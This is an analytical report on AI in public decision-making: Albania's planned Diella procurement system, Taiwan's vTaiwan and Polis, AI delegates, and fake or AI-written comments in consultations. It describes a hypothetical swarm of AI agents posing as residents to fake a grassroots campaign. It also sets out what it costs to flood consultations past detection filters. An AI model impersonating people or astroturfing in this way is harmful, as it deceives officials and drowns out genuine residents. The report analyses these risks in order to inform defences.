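There is no sign that Diella has decided any tender. In October 2025 DW found it was still giving simple answers on e-Albania, and the government had released no details of its training data, code or human supervision. In February 2026 Shehu still described it as a chatbot. In May 2026 Brojka wrote that AKSHI was expected to acquire a different AI system for procurement, and called Rama's announcement borderline public relations. Rama still uses the name Diella for the planned system, so the name now refers to both the existing chatbot and procurement software the government has yet to build.

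Rama described that software on 17 November 2026, in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He said Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. It would also use more than 40 public registers to assemble a file on each business, so that firms would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. He said the government was ready to start building the system and that Diella was "preparing" to help. Eight days earlier, the Constitutional Court had described Diella as a tool for processing data in tenders, but that seems to be its intended purpose rather than its current work.

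The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has given conflicting dates for bringing AI into procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that she aimed to do so by autumn of the following year. But according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from 7 October 2026, she said its use would begin within the autumn.

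Rama has not said who will sign the awards, only that decisions will remain human. Brojka lists four uses of AI that the procurement law has allowed since it was amended in 2024: helping to draft requests for proposals, supporting electronic auctions and standing lists of suppliers, pausing and restarting tenders after a complaint, and monitoring contracts. Choosing the winner is not among them. The amendments do not specify how anyone should check the system or which institution is liable if it goes wrong.

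### One tender, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to buy 20 ambulances. Under Rama's plan, the AI would help staff write the specification and work out a price limit. An official who wants a particular dealer to win could ask for a loading height that only that dealer's model has, and the software might include it. An ambulance driver could point out that this height serves no purpose if she saw the draft before bidding opened. Staff should also check where the AI got its price limit, because old contracts may contain inflated prices.

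The dealers then submit their bids, and the AI checks each firm against the public registers. This would remove one old form of corruption, because an official could no longer help a favoured dealer by pretending to lose a rival's certificate. But somebody with access to a register could still add a false tax debt to the rival's record, and somebody with access to the bids could tell the favoured dealer what price to beat. Each firm would need to see its own file before the deadline and have an official who must answer its objections, so that both mistakes and sabotage could be corrected.

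Two dealers qualify. The hospital gives the lower price 100 points and the higher price proportionally fewer. It also scores each offer for quality, then weights the two scores.

| | Dealer A | Dealer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €1.40 million | €1.55 million |
| Price score | 100 | 90.3 |
| Quality score | 70 | 85 |
| Total if price counts for 70% | **91.0** | 88.7 |
| Total if price counts for 50% | 85.0 | **87.7** |

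Dealer A wins if price counts for more than about 61% of the total, and Dealer B wins if it counts for less. An official who can roughly guess both offers can therefore choose the winner months in advance by setting the weight given to price. The AI would calculate the totals correctly either way, so a record of its calculations would show nothing unusual.

The AI is more likely to make a mistake in the quality score, for instance by misreading a warranty. Evaluators could catch such mistakes by reading the bids themselves, preferably before they see the AI's scores. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thought AI could make quality scoring more objective by suggesting detailed questions, or by replacing verdicts such as "sufficient" with numbers.

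Next, an official signs the award. She can refuse the AI's recommendation if it has misread the warranty, but she can also refuse a correct one because the other dealer has paid her. No rule can let her correct the AI's mistakes without also making corrupt refusals possible. The hospital can make corrupt refusals harder by publishing the AI's scores with her reasons for departing from them. She would also need to give reasons when she agrees, or she might sign everything, as most Polish counsellors did.

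Dealer A loses and complains. The amended law allows software to pause the tender automatically and restart it depending on the response to the complaint. If the software accepted an evasive response, the hospital could sign the contract before anybody had considered the complaint properly, so having a person approve every restart would be safer. An official could still rig this stage by dismissing a sound complaint, which is a reason to have somebody outside the hospital decide.

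Rama has promised that losing firms will be able to check the whole process by hand, page by page, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*. (Gjoni is a second avatar that he plans to introduce for procurement.) Dealer A could use that record to find the misread warranty. But a 50% weight for price looks like an ordinary choice, so to challenge it, Dealer A would need to know who chose it, when, and what that person knew about the bids.

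A contract that is awarded honestly can still be carried out corruptly. Dealer B could deliver ambulances without the promised equipment and bribe an inspector to accept them. The software could easily detect a late delivery, but somebody would have to look inside the ambulances to find that equipment was missing.

### Would an AI make tenders more honest?

An AI has no bank account and no relatives who could profit from a contract. It could apply the same rules to a minister's friend as to a stranger and record every step, including who changed a figure and when, while a committee that meets in private may leave no such record. Moving judgements from officials to software also leaves officials with fewer decisions they could take bribes for.

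But the bribe could go to somebody else. In the ambulance tender, that could be whoever wrote the specification, chose the weights or controlled the registers. The corruption could also be in the data. Brojka warns that an AI trained on past tenders may learn to favour firms that won through bribery, and would then make their success look legitimate. She recommends removing tenders flagged as corrupt from the training data. That would help, but it would miss the most successful frauds, which nobody has flagged.

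The people who run the system could also be corrupt. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials under restrictions, including house arrest. According to Shehu, prosecutors were investigating alleged corruption and abuse of office, reportedly over tenders for digital infrastructure and services. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, also reported alleged cooperation with a criminal group, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*.

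Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle funds. The opposition had also accused the government of wanting to use Diella to hide corruption, but Semini noted that it did not explain how. The public information about the AKSHI case does not establish either claim. The allegations in that case concern the agency's purchases, and Diella has not decided any tenders, so it can hardly have been used to rig one. The allegations are still a good reason not to let AKSHI be the only body that can inspect the procurement system.

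Centralisation makes this more important. If 200 public bodies evaluate their own bids, bribing one evaluator may secure one contract. If all 200 use the same scoring software, anyone who can secretly alter it can sell contracts in all of them. But an auditor would also have one system to examine instead of 200 committees. The gain in honesty therefore depends on whether somebody independent of both Rama and AKSHI can test the software and keep a separate copy of its records. A citizens' assembly might help set general rules, such as a minimum weight for price.

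Rama argues that procurement is already much cleaner than its reputation suggests. In his November speech, he said that direct negotiation without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% the previous year, and that only 23% of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union in 2025. These figures are encouraging about competition, but they don't measure whether the criteria were fair. The official could have picked the winner of the ambulance tender even though it had two bidders.

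The reply defeats the promise of tenders that are 100% free of corruption, but AI could still help. Moving the opportunities for corruption to a few well-recorded places would be an improvement if independent people were watching those places. AI can also help them watch. Brojka mentions a Brazilian government system called Alice that looks for signs of fraud in procurement, and an early-warning system that academics and citizens in Spain developed to detect suspicious tenders. Detection seems a safer place to start than awarding contracts, since a wrong award can leave a hospital without ambulances and a false alarm only wastes a few hours of an investigator's time.

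A government might prefer to say that its AI only assists. Albania does not yet have to follow the EU's AI Act, but as a candidate for membership it has promised to bring its laws into line. Brojka notes that a procurement system could escape the Act's "high-risk" category and its stricter duties if it only prepares work for a person to review. Rama's assurance that people will decide would support a claim to this exemption, even if those people almost always accepted the AI's ranking.

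### The Emirati cabinet adviser

The United Arab Emirates has promised something less dramatic than Albania but has gone further in practice, since its cabinet has already approved its AI adviser. As in Albania, people still formally make the decisions, but bad advice about a law may be harder to detect than a bad score in a tender. A dealer that loses an ambulance contract knows it lost, has money at stake and, under Rama's plan, could go through the file. Few people outside the Emirati cabinet would know what the AI had recommended or whether ministers had questioned it. The Emirates also have no opposition parties that could go to court, as the 39 Albanian members of parliament did.

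## Taiwan's online deliberation as a channel to government

Taiwan has opened two online channels for the public to take part in drafting rules, whereas people in the United Arab Emirates have little say over what their cabinet's AI adviser recommends. vTaiwan is a consultation process that volunteers run with government support, and Join is a government website for petitions. Anyone may use both, but neither lets the public force a ministry to act. vTaiwan also relies on software called Polis, which groups people by how they vote on statements and picks out those that opposing groups both accept, so an algorithm helps select what officials hear.

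### From a proposal to an official answer

In March and April 2014, students occupied Taiwan's parliament to protest against a trade agreement with China that the government was rushing through. Participedia's *vTaiwan* says the government then sought help from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers and activists who had helped organise the protests. At a g0v event that December, minister Jaclyn Tsai asked for volunteers to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. The volunteers' process has four stages.

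1. Proposal: people suggest issues at a weekly open meeting. An issue goes forward only if the responsible government body agrees to discuss it and the volunteers adopt it.
2. Opinion: for about a month, the organisers publish background documents, ask the people affected whom else to invite, and collect opinions in Polis. Ministries answer questions on a forum within a week.
3. Reflection: officials, experts and the most affected groups meet in person. Anyone can watch the live stream and send in questions. If opinions still seem unsettled, the organisers can return to the second stage.
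4. Legislation: participants and officials turn the points of agreement into a guideline, a policy or a bill. The government must accept the result or explain why it will not.

vTaiwan moved quickly at first. According to g0v's *vTaiwan 議題盤點*, a timeline of the early cases, the website opened in February 2015 with two topics, closely held companies and equity crowdfunding. The financial regulator approved crowdfunding rules in April, and parliament had amended company law by June. The best-known account of the process is *vTaiwan*, a 2018 paper by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues. Audrey Tang, a co-author who helped lead vTaiwan and later became digital minister, has since said that the paper describes the process as it was around 2016 and that things have changed.

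A petition on Join needs 5,000 supporters to advance. PDIS's *Collaborative Meeting Process*, a government guide, describes how officials take a petition to a meeting. A coordinator contacts the petitioner, confirms what the petition asks for and replies on the website. Officials then research the ministry's position and earlier debates, invite people with a stake in the issue, hold the meeting and respond to its results.

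The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that official replies on Join tended to be thorough and genuine, but that there was little in-depth discussion. It also called 5,000 signatures a low threshold for a petition. Latvia's petition site requires 10,000, although Latvia has less than a tenth of Taiwan's population. A successful petition on Join shows that 5,000 people want something, but gives no information about the people who would lose by it. Polis is meant to identify what both sides could accept.

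### How Polis finds agreement

Polis shows people short statements, one at a time, and they click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone else's, which makes it hard to start a quarrel. The votes form a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Here is a small invented example.

| | Drivers need a professional licence | I prefer Uber even when taxis are waiting | Every passenger must have insurance |
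|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Voter 2 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Voter 3 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Voter 4 | Disagree | Agree | Pass |

Voters 1 and 2 belong together, as do voters 3 and 4. With hundreds of voters and statements, nobody could spot such groups by eye, so Polis turns the votes into numbers and uses principal component analysis to draw a two-dimensional map. The map preserves as much of the difference between people as it can, so those who vote alike appear close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. Both methods use only the votes, not the meaning of the statements.

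Polis then scores each statement by its support across the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the organisation behind Polis, explains the formula. For each group, take

(1 + agreements) / (2 + votes)

and then multiply the results for all the groups. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 set that estimate at one half before anyone has voted, and prevent a division by zero.

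Suppose there is one group of 100 people and another of 50, and everybody votes on two statements.

| | Agreements in the group of 100 | Agreements in the group of 50 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 91/102 × 11/52 ≈ 0.19 |
| Statement B | 65 | 32 | 97 | 66/102 × 33/52 ≈ 0.41 |

Statement A would win a simple vote, but statement B scores more than twice as high because a majority of each group supports it. Both groups count equally despite their different sizes, so each person in the smaller group has more influence. One extra agreement in the smaller group would raise B's score by about 0.012, compared with 0.006 in the larger group.

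The Computational Democracy Project designed the formula to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". A small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it, even if everyone else supports it. This is valuable when the group is a minority whose rights are at risk, but the formula gives the same protection to company owners defending a privilege or to a group of fake accounts.

The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. If the votes stayed the same but all 150 people were in one group, A would score 101/152 (0.66) and B would score 98/152 (0.64), so A would win instead.

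### The Uber rules, from question to regulation

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013. According to Tang, vTaiwan's existing process did not work for the dispute over Uber, because its legitimacy depended on all the domestic parties joining a working group and agreeing. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) reports that the ministries of transport, economic affairs and finance asked vTaiwan to take the case in 2015. That July, vTaiwan opened a Polis conversation about UberX, a service in which people carried passengers in their own cars. The opening question, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), was whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars.

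People voted and wrote statements for four weeks. In a 2016 article, which Nishio excerpts in *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, Tang described how their opinions developed. Four groups soon merged into two. The group more hostile to Uber first backed a demand that Taipei cancel the company's registration. A week later, it backed a milder statement that the ministry should act against unlicensed vehicles. Participants could see which statements had the most support, which encouraged them to write ones that the other side might accept. One of these, with 95% agreement, asked the government to make the taxi industry improve until its drivers and passengers had the same quality of service as Uber's.

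The groups disagreed on some points. In Uber's analysis of the results, 81% of people who had used Uber accepted a statement about its safety, compared with only 34% of those who had not. Uber attributed non-users' doubts partly to misunderstanding and decided to publicise its safety features more. But people who have used Uber safely don't necessarily know who would pay after a crash.

That question came up on 27 August 2015, when officials, academics, Uber and the taxi industry met in person. Nearly 200 people watched online, according to the transcript on archive.tw (2015). The organisers presented six widely supported recommendations and admitted that some conflicted. The transport ministry answered that Uber was a taxi business because it set prices and dispatched drivers, and that Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis. Uber emphasised that 80–90% of participants wanted new regulations.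 It also cited the public's view that its drivers were not employees, but a critic replied that this was a matter for the law.

Someone asked which company provided the NT$20 million of insurance that Uber had promised for passengers and third parties. Uber's representatives did not name one, but after several more attempts to get an answer, they agreed to show the policy to the minister's office. Tsai closed the meeting by asking how much Uber earned in Taiwan and whether injured passengers would have to pursue claims abroad. Polis could show that people cared about safety, but people had to question Uber face to face to learn how little it could say about its insurance.

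Tang later summarised the consensus as three demands: that Uber pay taxes, display its registration and provide proof of insurance. UberX had not yet met these demands. In December 2016, legislators from all parties supported a change to the Highway Act that raised fines for illegal services. A transport official told the Taipei Times (2016) that the ministry hoped Uber would then offer legal taxi services. Uber instead began to work with rental-car companies.

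In 2019 the ministry restricted that arrangement with a new rule, Article 103-1, which required rental services to charge by the hour or day and their cars to return to the garage after each trip without picking up passengers on the way. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) argued that the rule's unstated purpose was to exclude Uber and protect established taxi fleets, and Uber accused the ministry of ignoring public input.

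After several months of talks, Uber agreed to supply its technology to taxi fleets under a government scheme, its second change of business model in Taiwan. Tang describes the outcome as a bargain in which Uber is now a registered taxi fleet and does not undercut metered fares, while taxis no longer have to be yellow and may charge more when demand is high. The same law allows care workers in rural areas to form cooperatives that carry passengers for extra income.

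These rules resemble what the public had agreed on in 2015, but the government needed four years, higher fines and a threat to Uber's rental business to put them in place. The ministry had argued from the start that Uber was a taxi business, so it might have reached a similar result without vTaiwan. The easing of the taxi rules is the most likely sign of public influence, because the ministry had at first defended those rules, while almost all the participants wanted taxis to improve.

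### Who shapes the result

The people who run a Polis conversation and those who write the software can influence its outcome. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 conversations from around the world, containing almost 6.9 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, but participants cast only about 33 votes each. Because participants usually don't vote on most statements, it matters which ones they see.

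Since January 2018, Polis has favoured statements that people agree with when it chooses what to show next. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports gets 121 times the weight of one that looks equally divisive but that everyone rejects. Unpopular statements may therefore disappear before many people have considered them, which makes the conversation look more harmonious. This did not affect the Uber case, because Polis gave all statements equal weight at the time. A bug restored equal weights from March 2025 to July 2026.

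The number of groups is also less certain than a Polis report suggests. The software always looks for between two and five groups, and each update starts from the groups it found before. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. He does not claim that his numbers are better, but a statement's score depends on the groups, so a government should at least check whether the statements it treats as consensus still score well under a different grouping.

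Organisers write the opening statements, a median of 23 per conversation, and decide whom to invite. They can also reject statements that participants submit. Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it groups participants, and does not tell the author. A ministry that ran its own conversation could use these powers to keep an unwelcome demand off the agenda. Letting volunteers run vTaiwan gives some protection against this, provided they publish what they reject and why.

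Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, objects to the word "consensus". She argues that Polis substitutes a pattern that a computer finds in people's votes for an agreement they reach by talking, and calls the results "illusions of consensus". The leader of a Dutch civic association told her that his group had stopped using Polis after one trial because it reported consensus among statements that had no real connection with each other. The Uber meeting offers some support for her view. One point the organisers presented was that technology and law should advance with the times, which hardly anybody would disagree with and which would not help an official write a regulation.

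Connor's criticism is strongest when a government treats Polis results as a decision, but vTaiwan uses them to set the agenda for a discussion. In an essay in Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Roy, Lessig and Tang consider the conversations before and after the vote as vital as Polis, because people use them to write better statements and then to turn shared statements into proposals. Other ways of summarising votes may still do better. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary based on a method from voting theory than by Polis's summary.

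### How often the government acted

vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) reports that more than 28 cases have gone through the process and that 80% of them led to "some decisive government action". That would be about 22 cases, an impressive number for a process in which officials may say no. But the figure comes from vTaiwan itself, and "decisive action" could mean a new law or something much smaller. Participedia makes the stronger claim that the government carried out over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals, which is not the same thing.

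Officials also choose which cases to accept. If a ministry accepts only issues on which it already wants to act, a high success rate is weak evidence of the public's power. According to Participedia, the government of President Tsai Ing-wen (2016–2024) used vTaiwan mostly for laws about the digital economy. When a dispute arose over electronic identity cards, which affected the state's power over citizens, Hung (2020) had to urge the government to use vTaiwan for it.

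vTaiwan apparently took on few new cases after its first three years. g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* listed 26 cases by the end of February 2018, with the same 80% success rate, and vTaiwan still counted only "more than 28" in December 2023. Jaclyn Tsai, who had commissioned vTaiwan and could get other ministries to take part, left office in 2016. Join gave officials a channel that they ran themselves, and critics complained that the new government made limited use of vTaiwan. Volunteers have less reason to give their time when they cannot be sure that a ministry will listen. vTaiwan has continued, however, and in December 2024 it helped to host a discussion of Taiwan's planned AI law, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

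Claims about participation also need care. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* reports more than 200,000 participants in vTaiwan's use of Polis, but Participedia gives that number as the size of the mailing list. Participedia cites a 2017 report by the British foundation Nesta, which found that Polis discussions drew between 350 and 2,300 people. g0v counts more than 4,000 participants in the Uber case. Even if all 28 cases had drawn 4,000 people each, the total would be 112,000, and many people would probably have been counted more than once.

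Participants choose whether to take part, so they are likely to be richer, better educated and more interested in the subject than the average resident. vTaiwan took only topics on which most of the people affected were online, but the Uber consultation may have left out many of those with the most to lose. An academic at the 2015 meeting said that only a third of taxi drivers had adopted dispatch technology, and that most still waited at ranks or drove around looking for passengers. The head of the Taipei taxi association did attend the meeting.

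When officials may ignore the result, the public's main protection is their duty to explain why. Journalists, opposition parties and courts can examine a point-by-point refusal, and a ministry that has issued one cannot as easily pretend that nobody objected. But a ministry willing to take the criticism can still refuse, or avoid explaining itself by declining the next topic. Citizens have a more secure role in Paris, where the council wrote a permanent citizens' assembly into its rules in 2021. In July 2024, the council adopted a bill on homelessness that assembly members had drafted with politicians and civil servants. Chwalisz, who describes this in Barry and colleagues' collection, reports that the group turned 43 initial ideas into 20 measures. The bill still needed a council vote, but the council could not simply ignore the assembly.

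### A lottery on online fraud

In 2024 Taiwan tried a different way of choosing participants, sortition. The digital ministry sent text messages to about 200,000 random telephone numbers, inviting people to discuss online fraud and false information. It then selected about 450 volunteers who, as a group, resembled the population. People who ignored the messages still had no chance of taking part.

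The members met online in March, in small video groups on a Stanford University platform. According to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), more than 30,000 people worldwide had used the platform by December 2025, including Taiwanese participants in a 2022 discussion of climate and energy. Software managed speaking turns, and language models helped summarise the discussions. The summaries let the ministry compare dozens of simultaneous conversations without waiting for staff to read every transcript.

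In July 2024, parliament passed an anti-fraud act. It requires large advertising platforms to verify who is behind an advertisement, and makes them share liability for victims' losses if they neglect their duties. Assembly members had supported measures of this kind. The government was already working on fraud before the assembly met, so the act was not entirely the assembly's doing, but the members gave the government evidence that ordinary residents would accept strict duties for platforms. The act covers fraud rather than false information in general, which would be much harder to regulate without restricting free speech.

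### AI that summarises what people want

Polis counts votes without a language model, but its developers have tested whether one could help participants find consensus. vTaiwan also tried language models in a 2023 project on rules for AI systems. A model could save people time by summarizing thousands of comments, but even an accurate summary can mislead. In the example with 150 voters, "most participants support statement A" would be accurate, but an official who read only that would not know that 40 of the 50 people in the smaller group had rejected it.

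One remedy would be to have participants vote in Polis on each sentence of the summary. This would catch a sentence that misrepresented one of the groups. But it would also reward vagueness, because "fares should be fair" would score better than any specific fare. Participants would have to judge separately whether each sentence was specific enough to act on. Connor expects language models to make the problem worse by producing generic statements that are widely acceptable and give an appearance of agreement.

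Helping people accept decisions they disagree with may be a better use of AI than seeking agreement, because every real decision has losers and a democracy depends on their accepting it. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help with this in *AI and Collective Decisions*. They recruited 181 people through an online research platform. An AI interviewed some of them aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on subjects such as the minimum wage. A language model then estimated how strongly each interviewee would support a proposal, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers placed the interviewees on an interactive map, where other participants could listen to clips of them describing relevant experiences. Interviewees could correct the model's estimates of their own views.

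All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the map considered the decisions more legitimate, reported more trust and thought better of people who disagreed with them. They were not consistently more curious about others or more willing to talk to them. Hearing opposing views sometimes made divisions more noticeable.

This is encouraging, but the participants had nothing to lose. A taxi driver whose income has fallen by a third may not be consoled by a recording of a satisfied Uber passenger. Making losers feel better about a decision is also risky because a government could use the same map to win acceptance for a bad one, so the map needs to come with a real chance of changing the decision.

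### AI that votes for people

A more radical proposal is to give every citizen an AI delegate. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from the research group Free Systems, describes delegates that could follow council meetings, file comments on planned rules, suggest how to vote, or even make policy alongside human supervisors. In Polis, a delegate could vote on all 128 statements in the median conversation, so the results would include people who don't have time to take part themselves.

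The essay is optimistic about the idea but reports serious faults in current systems. In one experiment, an AI's voting recommendations to shareholders matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in the wording of a proposal reversed the AI's recommendations. That would be especially damaging in Polis, where any participant can submit a statement in their own words. The group also found that agents changed their political attitudes after repetitive work, so a delegate's views could drift from those of the person it represents. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers.

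Even a reliable delegate would run on a model that a company controls and can alter at any time. One question in the essay is whether the delegate would file a complaint against its maker. If millions of delegates ran on the same model, they might also share its leanings. Polis could then show broad agreement between groups of citizens when it had measured one model's opinions many times over. Roy, Lessig and Tang warn that a state full of such delegates could hand human agency to "those who control the AI".

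Requiring people to approve each vote would put a human in the loop, but someone with 128 votes to approve might check them no more carefully than the Polish counsellors checked their profiles. A delegate that only monitored consultations and explained them would be safer. It could tell a taxi driver that the ministry was consulting on his licence, show him the statements most likely to affect his income, and leave the voting to him.

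## Fake and AI-written comments in public consultations

A comment is fake if its supposed author does not exist or did not agree to it. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received millions of comments in the names of people who had never agreed to send them. An AI-written comment can still be genuine if a real person asked for it and stands by it.

### The net neutrality consultation of 2017

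The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record at the time. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports where the fake comments came from.

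| Source | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign paid for by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

The 19-year-old must have automated the work, because sending 7.7 million comments at ten seconds each would take almost two and a half years nonstop. The industry campaign relied on companies called lead generators, which collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to advertise prizes and discounts and ask people who responded to join the campaign. According to Insurance Journal (2023), nearly all of them made up the responses instead. They copied names and addresses they already held, and one used information stolen in a data breach. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* mentions a comment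 in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

The industry wanted a large number of comments. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that the current chairman should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says regulators discovered the fraud only because hundreds of thousands of comments were so alike. The attorney general's office then obtained internal documents from the campaign. It never identified who sent 1.6 million comments, many of them with addresses outside the United States.

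Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more companies agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, for a total slightly above the $4.2 million the industry group had spent on the fake comments. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, because she had no evidence that they directly knew of the fraud. Companies that fund such campaigns therefore face little legal risk if they ask few questions about how the comments are collected.

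### What language models have changed

Software can find near-copies by checking how many short runs of words two comments share. "Please reject this fee because my family cannot afford a new heater" shares most of its runs with a version that says "boiler" instead of "heater". Neither version shares any with "We are retired, and replacing the furnace would use up our savings", although a language model could write all three from one instruction. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, warned in 2021 that AI would make fraudulent comments harder to detect.

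A dispute near Los Angeles shows how hard it can be to establish what happened in a consultation. In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted on rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item, but more than 20,000 emails opposed these rules, and the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a consultant had organised the emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered software for political campaigns.

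Staff contacted 172 of the people named in the emails, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Of the five who replied, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, the share of fakes could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Staff were also suspicious because one email thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule the agency had written, and several messages from supposedly different people came from the same CiviClick address.

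CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI for the campaign, although it became famous as an AI campaign. He says the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. It is also unclear how much the emails affected the result, because almost 40 local governments had objected to the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. Still, the consultant boasted that the emails had made a "massive difference", and two changed votes would have reversed the result.

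British officials judged that bots had sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). Many were duplicates, sent at high frequency from a few internet addresses. Almost all the suspected bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, whereas four in five of the remaining respondents supported them, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). If the government had counted every response, support would have fallen below one in five.

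Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) points out that the "AI bots" described in newspapers only ticked boxes and wrote no text. A simple script could have done that. The form also had 27 boxes for written comments. A sender who used a language model to fill them in differently each time, and spread the responses over many weeks and addresses, would have been much harder to catch.

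AI also causes difficulties when real people use it honestly. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people seeking environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email in 2026 and now requires a web form or post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that staff were struggling with long AI-written submissions, some inaccurate or irrelevant. One official noted that people could still paste AI text into the form, and another worried that some people might struggle to use it.

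Language models that draft comments may also leave out what a commenter, such as a union member, most needs to say. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules and had language models comment on proposed rules. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched what human commenters had said. The models' comments were also more general, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models agreed far more with the government's claims (up to 68%) than with those of labour unions (as little as 26%). Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not solve the problem.

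### Coordinated AI accounts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Taiwan's Audrey Tang, warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) of groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on their work and defines a swarm as a group of agents that keep partly stable identities, share information, adapt to people's reactions and pursue a common goal with some independence from their operators. This definition excludes botnets that repeat one message and sets of invented characters whose every move a person directs.

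Suppose someone used a swarm of AI agents to try to stop the rules on gas heaters. One agent, posing as a retired plumber, could spend months in a neighbourhood forum and learn that complaints about old wiring won the most sympathy. Other agents could then write to the air district about wiring, each describing a different house and telling a different story. To the staff, this would look like a genuine local campaign by neighbours who had talked to one another. Nobody has shown that any of the campaigns described above used a swarm.

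### Why counting comments stops working

Officials used to learn something from the number of comments, because writing one took effort. Here is a rough comparison of the cost of producing 20,000 differently worded comments of about 200 words each, using assumed wages and prices. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

| Method | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | Ten minutes per comment at $20 an hour | About $66,700 |
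| Language model | 300 tokens per comment at $10 per million tokens | $60 |

Even at ten times that price, the model would cost only $600. The industry campaign of 2017 paid about 49 cents per fake comment, or $9,900 for 20,000, but that price included the names. Now that text is almost free, names, addresses and delivery are likely to make up most of the cost.

Suppose 5,000 residents comment on a rule and 3,000 of them (60%) support it. An opponent can add 5,000 fake objections for $15 and reduce apparent support to 30%. If the agency installs a filter that catches 90% of fakes, the opponent can send 50,000 for $150, and 5,000 will still get through. If the filter caught 99%, getting 5,000 through would cost $1,500. If it also wrongly rejected 5% of genuine comments, it would discard those of 250 residents.

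Some US agencies may be making themselves more vulnerable to fake comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. This could save staff a lot of reading, but totals based on those labels would include any fake comments that had not been filtered out.

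### Remedies and their costs

A California law signed in September 2026 excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may take part in several kinds of public proceedings, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026), noted that no agency treated AI systems as people anyway, so the effect was unclear. In June, the bill's author agreed to protect people who use AI for their own comments, including people with disabilities, as long as they send no more than a person ordinarily would. The bill also let agencies use detection tools that large AI developers must provide. The committee describes these as tools for images, audio and video, so they might expose a fake witness on a video call but would not help an agency check 20,000 emails.

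**State digital identity** would be much more effective. If everyone had to log in through a national register, each person could comment only once, and nobody could use a dead person's name without their credentials. This would have stopped almost all the fake comments of 2017. It would also shut out people without valid papers or a suitable device, and perhaps foreign residents, who are affected by the rules too. And it could give the state a list of people who had opposed it. California's open-meeting law allows people to comment under an alias. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, objected to SB 1159 partly because officials would probably have to invade commenters' privacy to find out which were human. The First Amendment Coalition, which defends free speech, feared that an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and ignore them.

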